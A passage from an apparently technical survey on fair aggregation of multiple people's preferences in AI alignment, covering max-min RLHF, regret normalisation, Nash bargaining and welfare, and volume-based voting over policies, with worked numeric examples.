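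Montero and colleagues worry that a large success on one objective can hide a serious failure on another, so their method penalises variance between the different rewards for the same response. This is not the variance that normalisation equalises. Suppose one response earns rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and another earns 0.5 and 0.5. The averages are equal, so the penalty favours the second response. Adding 0.8 to the second reward for both responses gives the first 0.9 and 0.9 and the second 0.5 and 1.3, so the penalty then favours the first. Summing the rewards would rank the two responses equally in both cases. To use such a penalty for people, a designer would need to know how well off Ana is compared with Ben, as well as how their units compare.

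## Maximising the utility of the worst-off group

A designer also needs to know how well off Ana is compared with Ben to protect whichever of them is worse off. The *max-min rule*, or egalitarian rule, chooses the policy that makes the lowest utility as high as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*, with groups of annotators in place of individuals. They worried that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons would serve the majority and neglect everyone else.

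### What pooling does to a minority

A pooled dataset averages the groups' answers, weighted by group size. Suppose 80% of annotators have Ana's utilities, 20% have Ben's, and β is 0.2 for all of them. Ana's group prefers A to C in 88% of comparisons and Ben's group does in 12%, so the pooled figure is 73%. That is 15 percentage points from the majority's figure and 61 from the minority's.

Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how far the parameters of the pooled reward model must lie from those that fit a particular group:

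distance ≥ ε·(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the annotators, D limits the size of the reward model's features, and ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups and one pair of responses, ε is the gap between the groups' answers, which is 0.76 in the example.

Their impossibility theorem extends the bound to the trained policy. A policy trained on the pooled reward gives the group less than a policy trained for that group alone, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual. (The published proof squares the 4D but forgets to square ε·(1 − η). Correcting this makes the bound smaller, but it stays positive.)

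The theorem is a fair criticism of pooling, but it doesn't support the max-min rule in particular. If two groups have different ideal policies, any single policy, including the max-min policy, falls short for at least one of them.

### Sorting annotators and training for the lowest reward

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard method for data that comes from a mixture of unknown sources. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Two steps then alternate until the groups settle:

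- *Assignment.* For each annotator and each reward model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's recorded answers. The annotator joins the group whose model has the highest product.
- *Refitting.* Fit each reward model again, using only the answers of the annotators now in its group.

This requires data that shows which answers came from the same annotator. Commenting on a related method that trains policies directly, Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds considerable complexity and lacks guarantees. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and others that two-way comparisons may be unable to separate hidden groups without further structure or richer feedback. The assignment step could also sort people by how carefully they answer, because two annotators with the same preferences but different values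 of β fit best under reward models with different units.

Once each group u has a reward function r_u, training looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u] − drift penalty

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Group size doesn't matter at this stage, so a group with 1% of the annotators gets the same protection as one with 99%. However, the rule allows a large loss for everyone else in exchange for a tiny gain to the worst-off group, as long as no other group falls below it.

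### The experiments of 2024

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the annotators. It covered three pairs of groups with opposed tastes. In one pair, one group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. On 50 test prompts, GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. The table gives these win rates as percentages. The ratios give the numbers of users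 from each pair's first and second groups who supplied comparisons for a single reward model.

| Training method | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the single reward model for the first pair predicted 42% of the minority's answers correctly, which is worse than guessing. Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over that baseline. But the grouping step used equal numbers of users from both groups, so the 1:1 results are a closer comparison. In those results, the second group gained 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, chance could produce a difference of several points.

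The win rates also can't measure only the taste for friendly or unfriendly responses. If one group wanted exactly the opposite of the other, their win rates would add up to 100%, but the two groups' rates under max-min add up to 113%. GPT-4's judgments probably also reflected qualities that both groups liked.

EM recovered the simulated groups perfectly by its fourth round when the 60 users were split evenly. But *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review setup and found that the minority needed a share of about 20% before max-min training brought it near parity with the majority. The method learns each group's reward from that group's answers alone, so a small group gets an inaccurate reward model, which training then uses to protect it.

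Their remedy is a layer of the reward model that all groups share, followed by separate weights for each group. In a version of the film-review task where both groups valued brevity, a minority of 1% scored 0.69 with the shared layer and 0.59 without it, compared with 0.81 from training on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, the shared layer helped minorities of 10% or less, but the original method did better for minorities of 15% and 20%.

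### Comparing levels of utility

None of these experiments tests whether the group with the lowest reward is the worst off. Preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an arbitrary constant. These constants don't affect which option has the highest total reward, but they can change which option the max-min rule selects.

Suppose the assistant may choose between A, B and C at random. On the original numbers, the max-min rule picks B with probability 10/13 and C with probability 3/13. Ana and Ben then both expect 70/13, or about 5.4, and no lottery gives both of them more. Adding 5 to each of Ben's utilities makes them 5, 9 and 15. His preferences don't change, but the rule now picks A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7. Ana's expected utility rises to about 7.9. Ben's falls to about 2.9 on his original scale, because the added constant made him look better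 off.

Adding 10 or more makes A certain, and subtracting 10 or more makes C certain. A designer can obtain every Pareto optimal lottery by varying the constant between those limits. This is equivalent to changing the weights in a weighted sum. With the original numbers, the rule is equivalent to giving Ana a weight of 6/13 and Ben 7/13, because B and C tie for the highest total at those weights. After the addition, the weights are 4/7 and 3/7.

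Tripling Ben's utilities from 0, 4 and 10 to 0, 12 and 30 also moves the choice towards Ana, with A chosen with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Under the sum, the same tripling gave Ben his favourite option. A careful annotator whose fitted scores are large can therefore lose influence under the max-min rule, depending on where the zero lies.

Because the rule compares averages over lotteries, it needs comparable units as well as comparable levels. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which is about sharing cuts in electricity generation fairly, calls this assumption *cardinal full comparability*. It is stronger than what a sum requires. In the theory in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), people's utilities are comparable when a common unit can express all of them, but choosing the unit still leaves an additive constant open for each person.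 Knowing that Ana and Ben had the same β would therefore give them a common unit, but it would not show who was worse off, which the max-min rule requires.

Neither algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* has a step that sets the zeros. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so any constant the network adds keeps its starting value unless some other part of the training changes it. Two developers with the same data could therefore identify different groups as worst off.

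The same difficulty affects a lemma in *SharedRep-RLHF*, where Mukherjee and colleagues state that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over the possible responses. Adding a constant to a group's reward doesn't change its ideal policy, but a large enough constant changes which group has the lowest reward. The lemma can therefore hold only if something else fixes the zero point of each group's reward.

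### Choosing a baseline

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, recognise the problem. They point out that if one group's rewards are below another's for every response, the max-min policy depends largely on the first group and ignores the other. They list two existing remedies, which are to subtract each group's lowest reward or to standardise by the mean and standard deviation. Each amounts to a claim about when two groups are equally well off, and the claims can conflict:

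| What counts as zero for each person | The max-min rule picks |
|---|---|
| Their worst option | B (77%) or C (23%) |
| Their best option | B (77%) or C (23%) |
| The average of A, B and C | B (85%) or C (15%) |
| A starting policy that picks A 80% of the time, B 10% and C 10% | A (61%) or B (39%) |

The last row uses a reference policy as the baseline, which is usually the model before preference training. Each group's zero is then its utility under that policy, so the rule compares how much each group gains from training. That comparison could be reasonable if the reference policy treated the groups fairly. Here the reference policy gives Ana 8.7 and Ben 1.4, and the rule raises both by the same amount, so Ana's lead over Ben doesn't shrink. A model that already reflects the majority's tastes would be a poor baseline for a method meant to protect minorities.

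The second row measures each person's *regret*, or shortfall from the best they could have had. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) proposes minimising the largest regret of any subgroup in statistical learning generally. Adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities has no effect, because the constant cancels when his regret is calculated. The unit still matters, since tripling his utilities raises C's probability from 23% to 60%. Another limitation is that a group has zero regret if it gets its favourite option, even when all its options are bad.

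Wang and colleagues use a normalisation that turns out to be a form of regret. For each prompt, they subtract the quantity

c·log E[exp(r/c)]

from a group's reward r, where c is the strength of the drift penalty and the average is over the reference policy's responses. This quantity is the most that the group's reward, less the penalty, could reach on that prompt. What remains of the objective is −c times the KL divergence between the chosen policy and the group's own ideal policy. The max-min policy is therefore the one whose largest divergence from any group's ideal is as small as possible.

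Wang and colleagues prove that this policy's probability for each response is proportional to the product of the groups' ideal probabilities for it, each raised to the power of that group's weight. A developer who already has a trained policy for each group can compute the weights without further reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reference policy picks A, B and C equally often and c is 5. The method then gives them probabilities of 31%, 35% and 34%. Adding a constant to Ben's utilities doesn't change these probabilities, but tripling his utilities changes them to 14%, 28% and 58%. The normalisation sets the zero point in a principled way, but it relies on the same drift penalty meaning the same thing for both groups.

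### Measuring each group against its own best policy

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, published in October, avoid ranking the groups by level. They ask how well a policy serves each group compared with the best that one fixed policy could do for that group. For group k and policy π,

distortion of π for k = (highest average utility that a fixed lottery can give k) / (average utility that π gives k)

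The fixed lottery is subject to the same limit on drift as π. But π may vary its responses according to users' groups, so its distortion can fall below 1.

If the groups don't overlap, developers could run Nash learning in each one. Overlapping groups, such as women and coffee experts, make this harder because a user in both can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of K groups as its own group could require up to 2^K separate policies and leave little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery and one weight for each group. Each training user compares responses once, and the algorithm uses that comparison to update every group the user belongs to. A user then receives a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries.

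With enough data, every group's distortion is at most K(β), the factor that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if group membership carries no information about preferences. The bound is much better when a group's members largely agree. For example, if the best fixed lottery gives a group an average utility of 0.8, and its members would average 0.85 with their individual favourites, the group is guaranteed about 0.73 at β = 4.6, compared with 0.34 under the general bound.

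One test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, and the ratings served as utilities for scoring its results. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population. But picking a coffee uniformly at random achieved 1.12, so this dataset left little room for improvement. In a second test, on ratings of six answers that a language model produced under different personas, the figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice.

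Like Gölz and colleagues' bound, the theorem assumes utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for everyone. Multiplying all utilities in a group by the same number leaves the group's distortion unchanged, so the definition needs no common scale across groups, but it does need one within each group because it averages the members' utilities. Like the population-wide ratio, it also depends on where zero utility is set.

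Brodkey and colleagues contrast their guarantee with a method by Ramesh and others that minimises the largest training loss among the groups. A group with a smaller loss can still be far from its own best result. Loss levels are also hard to compare between groups. A group that answers almost at random has a high loss under every model, so the method may concentrate on that group even when nothing can be improved for it.

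A chatbot with individual accounts can solve this by giving different users different responses, but an assistant shared by Ana and Ben must make one choice for both of them. If Ana and Ben belong to separate groups, each group's benchmark is its favourite option, and no single choice among A, B and C can meet both.

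## Nash welfare and the choice of a zero point

An assistant can compare every choice with what Ana and Ben would have if they didn't share one, instead of measuring each person against their favourite option. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash used this comparison in a rule for sharing the gains from cooperation. The rule needs no exchange rate between Ana's units and Ben's, but it does require specifying what happens if they fail to agree.

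### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash considered two people who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. If they don't cooperate, they get a fallback outcome, and their utilities from it, d₁ and d₂, are the *disagreement point*. Nash set both to zero, which fixes the zero of each function and leaves only the units arbitrary.

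The *Nash bargaining solution* is the lottery over the available options that maximises

(E[u₁] − d₁)·(E[u₂] − d₂)

among the lotteries that leave neither person worse off than the fallback. Tripling Ben's utility triples the value of his fallback too, so his gain triples under every lottery and the same lottery still has the highest product. Adding a constant to his utility raises E[u₂] and d₂ equally, so it cancels.

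Suppose the fallback is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben. B has the highest product of any single option, 28, but a lottery can do slightly better. If the assistant picks B with probability p and C otherwise, the product is

7p·(10 − 6p)

The product of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities is highest at p = 5/6, where it is about 29.2. Ana's expected utility is then about 5.8 and Ben's is 5. Tripling Ben's utilities raises the highest product to 87.5, but it still occurs at p = 5/6.

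Now suppose that Ben's fallback is worth 4 to him, perhaps because he could afford a simple assistant of his own. His gain is then 6 − 6p and the product is 42·p·(1 − p), so the solution is half B and half C. Ana's expected utility falls to 3.5 and Ben's rises to 7, although neither has changed their mind about A, B or C. Nash's rule avoids the need for a common unit of utility by using a disagreement point, and the choice depends heavily on where that point lies.

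In Nash's example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't show that Bill got the better deal, because Nash treats the scale of each utility function as arbitrary. Doubling Jack's utilities would make his gain 10 without changing the bargain.

### The four axioms

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the axioms behind the rule:

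- *Pareto optimality.* The agreement is Pareto optimal among the available lotteries.
- *Symmetry.* If swapping the two people leaves the available utility pairs and the disagreement point unchanged, both get the same utility.
- *Scale invariance.* A positive affine transformation of anyone's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence.* If some options become unavailable but the agreed one remains, the agreement stands.

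Only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies all four. The example with fallbacks of 0 illustrates the proof. Scale invariance lets us divide Ana's utilities by 5.83 and Ben's by 5, so that the solution gives each of them 1. A then gives Ana 1.71 and Ben 0, B gives them 1.2 and 0.8, and C gives them 0 and 2. None of these pairs adds up to more than 2, so no lottery over them does either.

We can place all these pairs in a larger, symmetric problem where no pair has a total above 2. The answer to that problem must be (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto optimality. Since (1, 1) is also available in the original problem, contraction independence makes it the answer there too.

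The rescaling also sets an exchange rate, multiplying Ben's original points by about 1.17 relative to Ana's. At that rate, B and C tie for the highest total. The Nash solution therefore maximises a weighted sum, with weights determined by the options and the fallback. If Ben's utilities triple, the rate falls to a third of its previous value.

At these weights, any move away from the solution changes people's gains by percentages that add up to zero or less. Moving to B would raise Ana's gain by 20% and cut Ben's by 20%, while moving to A would raise hers by 71% and cut his by 100%. So when n people can use lotteries, each gets at least 1/n of the largest gain they could get without pushing anyone below the fallback, and Ben gets exactly half of that maximum.

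For larger groups the rule multiplies everyone's gains, so the number of people who share a preference affects the result, unlike under the max-min rule. With nine people like Ana and one like Ben, the solution is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which gives Ben about 1.3. Nash described symmetry as equality of bargaining skill. Without the symmetry axiom, Pareto optimality, scale invariance and contraction independence also permit *weighted* Nash rules. These raise each person's gain to a power that represents their bargaining strength, and someone must choose the powers.

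Contraction independence is the disputed axiom. One clear advantage for a designer is that options nobody would agree to don't affect the choice. Option D (−20 for Ana, 3 for Ben) changed the choice under range and variance normalisation, but it has no effect on the Nash solution as long as the fallback stays the same.

Critics of the axiom think some of the options it ignores are relevant. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule*, which Kıbrıs traces to this dispute, gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could get. It picks B with probability 10/13 and C with probability 3/13, whatever unit Ben's utility is measured in. If A becomes unavailable, Ana's largest possible gain falls from 10 to 7 and the probability of B falls to 5/8. Under the Nash rule, the probability of B stays at 5/6. One can argue that Ana has lost a claim to something better, or that losing an option she wasn't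 going to get should make no difference.

### Products of returns in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers use the product of several agents' returns, or its n-th root, as an objective called *Nash welfare*. (The name of Nash learning from human feedback refers instead to the Nash equilibrium.) Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this objective from axioms that require Pareto optimality, equal treatment of the agents, continuity and a form of independence under which only ratios of returns matter. For example, if switching policies doubles Ana's return and halves Ben's, the switch must be judged the same way whether Ana's return started at 1 or at 100. When every state offers at least four actions, only the product and its increasing transformations satisfy these axioms.

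Nash welfare compares utilities by their ratios, so it requires a meaningful zero point. Mandal and Gan assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which makes a return of 0 the implicit fallback for everyone. Potential-based shaping can then change the Nash solution, even though it doesn't change which policy maximizes a sum of returns. If Ben's potential at the starting state is 4, the Nash solution moves to half B and half C, as though his fallback were worth 4. A designer can avoid this by applying the same shaping to the fallback's return and subtracting it.

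Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives every agent at least 1/n of what that agent would get from the max-min policy, and that no larger fraction holds in general. For Ana and Ben, the guarantee is about 2.7 each, well below the 5.8 and 5 they actually get.

Learning in an unknown environment looks much harder. With n agents and episodes of H steps, Mandal and Gan's lower bound on the accumulated shortfall in the product grows like (H/2)ⁿ, whereas their bounds for the max-min rule don't grow with n. Part of this difference comes from the scale of the product of n returns, which can be as large as Hⁿ. Divided by Hⁿ, their upper bound grows only in proportion to n. But when agents' interests conflict, the best achievable product may be far below Hⁿ, so the relative loss could still be large.

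A designer must also decide whether to average each user's rewards across runs before multiplying. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) compare two policies for two users. The first gives a reward of 1 to a randomly chosen user and nothing to the other. The second always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. Averaging first favours the random policy, although it leaves one user with nothing in every run. Fan and colleagues therefore compute Nash welfare within each run and average the results, which favours the even split.

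For Ana and Ben with fallbacks of 0, their approach picks B for certain, because A and C each score zero. With Ben's fallback at 4, no single option leaves both of them better off, so the approach has no option to pick. It is also harder to compute than taking the averages first, for which an efficient method exists. Fan and colleagues prove that, on standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy under their approach, even in a small deterministic environment.

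The best policy under their approach may also depend on past rewards. An assistant that buys dessert for a household, for instance, should consider whose favourite it bought last week. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, keeps a running total of each user's rewards and chooses actions by considering that total together with expected future rewards. Scale invariance saves engineers from having to tune the relative sizes of users' rewards, as they say, but engineers still have to choose each user's zero point.

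### Learning the rewards of known parties

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines Nash welfare with RLHF for several parties. Its example has two equally large parties. One values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single reward model scores all three options equally. If the system learns the two rewards separately and multiplies them, as Nash welfare does, the products are 0, 0.25 and 0, so B wins. Learning the rewards separately isn't enough to select B, because adding them still gives a three-way tie.

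Zhong and colleagues, who revised the work in 2026, assume that developers know which party made each comparison, so their method doesn't have to infer the groups. It works on a fixed dataset in three steps:

- *Shared estimation.* Each response has d features, and a party's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are θₘ = U·αₘ, where U is a table with r columns that all parties share and αₘ is a list of r numbers for party m. If r is much smaller than d, everyone's data helps to find U and each party's own data only has to determine r numbers.
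- *Confidence sets.* Around each party's estimate, the method draws a region that probably contains the true reward.
- *Pessimistic choice.* For each policy, it finds the lowest Nash welfare that any rewards in these regions would give. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Pessimism matters because a response with few comparisons can get a high estimated reward by luck.

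The method considers only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a given prompt. It averages each party's reward over prompts, then combines the parties' averages.

The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best by at most a constant times

C*·√[(r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, or from the party with the fewest if the numbers differ, and M is the number of parties. The r² term comes from learning each party's own r numbers. The middle term comes from learning the shared table, and it shrinks as M grows because every party's comparisons help to estimate that table. The logarithm of M/δ comes from requiring the estimates to be right for all the parties at once. C* measures how poorly the data covers the responses that the best policy would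 give, and it is large if annotators rarely compared those responses.

For instance, with 1,000 features, r = 3, 500 parties and δ = 0.05, the three terms inside the large brackets are about 9, 124 and 9. Fitting each party separately would replace them with a number of order 1,000. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors. Quadrupling n halves the bound. Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate, although a gap of √r remains between their upper and lower bounds.

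Their bounds for the sum and the max-min rule have the same form, so a designer has little reason to choose among these rules based on how much data is available.

One test of the method used 24 simulated parties in three equal clusters with different tastes. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate fits did at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Two pooled reward models, one of which gave every party equal total weight, stayed well short of the best however much data they had. The scoring used the true rewards and took their zeros as given, so it tested how well the system learned but not whether it had a sensible zero.

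### The constant that keeps rewards positive

A product of rewards makes sense only if the rewards are positive, but Bradley–Terry scores can be negative. Zhong and colleagues therefore add the same constant C₀ to every party's rewards. If B is the maximum length of a party's weight vector and L is the maximum length of a feature vector, no score can be below −BL, so any C₀ above BL makes every reward positive. The constant also keeps rewards away from zero, where a small error in one party's reward could greatly change the geometric mean.

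Comparisons can't identify C₀, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different value can change the chosen policy. The constant also destroys the scale invariance that they give as an advantage of Nash welfare. Suppose the assistant must choose A, B or C without a lottery:

| Constant added to every utility | Products for A, B and C | Choice | Products if Ben's original utilities are tripled | Choice |
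|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 28, 0 | B | 0, 84, 0 | B |
| 5 | 75, 108, 75 | B | 75, 204, 175 | B |
| 100 | 11,000, 11,128, 11,000 | B | 11,000, 11,984, 13,000 | C |

With the tripled utilities, C wins whenever the constant is above about 7.6. To see why, let a and b be Ana's and Ben's utilities for an option and expand the product:

(C₀ + a)·(C₀ + b) = C₀² + C₀·(a + b) + a·b

The first term is the same for every option. When C₀ is large, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the rule ranks options almost exactly by the sum of people's utilities. It then needs an exchange rate between those utilities, which Nash's product was supposed to make unnecessary.

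Zhong and colleagues are right that multiplying a party's whole reward, constant included, leaves the choice unchanged. But comparisons don't determine the unit of the score to which the constant is added. If Ben answers more carefully, his fitted scores grow while C₀ stays the same, and he gains influence just as he does under a sum. Requiring C₀ to exceed BL makes the problem worse. If the scores go up to 30, BL must be at least 30, already far above 7.6.

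Adding a constant to the utilities also weakens an efficiency guarantee. Zhong and colleagues prove that their policy is approximately Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deterministic policy gives every party at least as much utility and some party more than 1 + τ times as much. Raising Ana's utility from 7 to 10 is an improvement of 43%. Adding 100 to both figures reduces the improvement to less than 3%, so with τ at 0.03 a policy could miss it and still count as approximately Pareto optimal.

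An earlier version of the paper subtracted each party's lowest reward for the prompt instead of adding a constant. The zero is then each party's worst response, and neither the unit nor the constant in the learned scores affects the result. However, the data must cover the worst responses as well as the best ones, and a bad option can again change which response wins. If D is available, Ana's gains from A, B, C and D are 30, 27, 20 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 4, 10 and 3. Adding D makes C win, with a product of 200 against 108 for B, even though both people prefer B to D.

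### Candidates for the disagreement point

Scale invariance survives if the fallback is an actual outcome, because its value then changes with each person's scale. Choosing that outcome is difficult, but once it is chosen, engineers can find its value by including it among the options that annotators compare. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives each person's gain over the fallback, multiplied by that person's β. The unknown βs multiply every option's Nash product by the same number, so Ben's influence doesn't depend on how carefully he answers.

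| Fallback | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome as bad as each person's worst option | 0 | 0 | B (83%) or C (17%) |
| A, B or C with equal probability | 5.7 | 4.7 | B (85%) or C (15%) |
| A coin toss between the two favourites | 5 | 5 | B (77%) or C (23%) |
| A starting model that picks A 80% of the time, B 10% and C 10% | 8.7 | 1.4 | A (61%) or B (39%) |
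| The status quo, if it is C | 0 | 10 | C |

The model before preference training is a convenient zero point because engineers can sample its responses and ask annotators to compare them with new ones. But if that model already favours Ana, the Nash bargain preserves most of her advantage, much as the max-min rule did.

Using a completely untrained model, which produces gibberish, as the zero point avoids that bias but creates another. Suppose gibberish is 100 points worse than Ana's worst option and 300 points worse than Ben's, each on their original scale. The products are then 33,000 for A, 32,528 for B and 31,000 for C, so A wins. Ben loses influence over the choice between sensible answers because he minds gibberish more.

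Using the status quo as the zero point ensures that nobody ends up worse off than today. But if today's arrangement is already somebody's favourite, no agreement can make that person better off, so the rule changes nothing. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024) makes a similar choice for single training steps, where the groups in the data bargain over how to update a model and the disagreement point is an update of zero. This protects every group from an immediate loss, but where the model stops may depend on where it started.

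Random choice treats people more evenly, but it depends on how the designer lists the options. If the list contained ten paraphrases of A and one version each of B and C, the fallback would be worth about 8.9 to Ana and 1.2 to Ben. The solution would then be A with probability 67% and B with probability 33%. Paraphrases don't affect a coin toss between favourites, but it requires agreement on whose favourites to include.

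Because each person can insist on the fallback, each also has a veto. Kıbrıs's model assumes that some agreement leaves everyone better off than disagreement, which is plausible for two people but much less so for a million users. If even one of them can't gain, the product is zero for every permitted option, and the rule can't distinguish between those options even when the differences matter a great deal to everyone else.

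### Whether a strong fallback should count

When Ben's fallback rose from 0 to 4, his expected utility rose from 5 to 7 and Ana's fell from 5.8 to 3.5. He didn't need the extra to make the deal worthwhile, because 5 was already better than 4. The objection is that people with money or power usually have better fallbacks, so a system that bargains on everyone's behalf will give them a larger share of what it produces.

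How serious this is depends on what the rule is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes a description of how negotiations end from a recommendation that an arbitrator might make, and reads Nash's theory as a description. A description should reflect that Ben can walk away more easily than Ana. A designer who wants to treat them fairly needs a separate argument for letting that difference affect what the assistant does.

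Threats make the problem worse. In Nash's 1950 model, neither person can affect the other without consent. Suppose instead that Ben can commit in advance to sabotage if talks break down, which would leave Ana at −3 and himself at −1. The solution moves from 83% B to 70% B, and Ben's expected utility rises from 5 to about 5.8, even though carrying out the threat would hurt him.

Nash took up more general games in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), where he derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes his later *threat game*, from 1953. Each player chooses what to do if talks fail. These choices set the disagreement point, and the players then receive the payoffs that the Nash bargaining solution gives for it. Nash proved that this determines a unique disagreement point in his two-person game.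 An assistant that used this point would have to treat its principals' ability to harm one another as a legitimate basis for their claims.

The rule also favours people who are comfortable with risk. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The European Union has utility 1 − t, the candidate has utility t, and disagreement is worth 0 to both. The rule sets the tariff at one half. If the candidate becomes risk-averse, so that its utility is √t, the tariff falls to one third. A small tariff now brings the candidate closer to its maximum utility than it did before, so the product of the two utilities is highest when the European Union gets the larger share.

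*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the same pair of utility functions to dividing a pie. The risk-neutral person gets 67% of the pie under the Nash rule and 62% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so switching to the second rule reduces the penalty for risk aversion but doesn't remove it.

A designer can limit the influence of wealth and threats by choosing a fallback that the principals can't alter, such as the coin toss between favourites. Ana and Ben would then expect about 5.4 each, whatever Ben could get elsewhere. But if Ben really has an alternative worth 7, he would do better to take it, and Ana would get only her own fallback.

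## Ranking policies by volume instead of by utility

Nash's rule needs no common unit, but somebody still has to choose the fallback that sets each utility's zero. Voting needs neither a unit nor a zero, because it uses only each principal's ranking of the options. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use voting rules to turn several principals' learned rewards into one policy.

A system with 243 states and 6 actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies that always take the same action in the same state, and infinitely many that choose actions at random. Nobody can count how many of these Ana ranks below a given policy. Alamdari and colleagues instead treat the set of all policies as a solid shape and measure the volume of the part she ranks below that policy.

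### The occupancy polytope

The *occupancy* d(s, a) of a policy is the long-run share of steps that the system spends in state s taking action a. With discounting, later steps count for less. Suppose a robot works in a kitchen and an office, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other room. It might spend 30% of its steps staying in the kitchen, 50% staying in the office and 10% on each of the two moves. We can work out the policy from these four numbers. For instance, the robot is in the kitchen for 40% of its steps and leaves on 10%, so when it is there it moves a quarter of the time.

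Not every list of numbers is possible. The shares can't be negative, they must add up to one, and the robot has to enter each room as often as it leaves. In general, for every state s,

Σ d(s, a) over actions a = Σ P(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′) over states s′ and actions a′

where P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. All these conditions are linear, so the possible lists form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, usually in a very large number of dimensions. A principal's average return is linear too. It is the sum of d(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward function. The policies that Ana likes less than a given one therefore all lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope.

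Principal i's rank for a policy π is the share of the volume on that side:

Fᵢ(π) = volume of policies whose return for i is no higher than π's / total volume

Fᵢ(π) is also the probability that a policy drawn uniformly at random from the polytope would be no better for i than π. If we replace R with a·R + b, where a is positive, every return J becomes a·J + b, because the occupancies add up to one. The policies keep their order, so Fᵢ(π) doesn't change. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either.

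When the assistant makes a single choice among A, B and C, there is one state, and the occupancies are just the probabilities of the three options. The polytope is a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. If a lottery gives Ana an expected utility of t, the share of the triangle that she likes no better is

t²/70 for t up to 7, and 1 − (10 − t)²/30 above that

So B ranks above 70% of the triangle for Ana, and a similar calculation gives 40% for Ben. With three options and one state, these percentages always equal their range-normalised values for B, but the two scales differ for lotteries. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5 to Ana, halfway up her range, but it ranks above only 36% of the triangle.

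Sen's theorem still applies, but the method avoids its impossibility result by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The difference in volume between policies A and B depends on which other policies exist.

### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

The *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, gives any x% of the voters the power to veto x% of the options. In the volume version, a coalition containing a share s of the principals can block a policy if its members all prefer some region of the polytope to that policy, and the region has at least 1 − s + ε of the volume, where ε is a small tolerance. For example, a coalition of 60% can block a policy if its members all prefer the same region to it and that region fills slightly more than 40% of the polytope. The core consists of the policies that no coalition can block.

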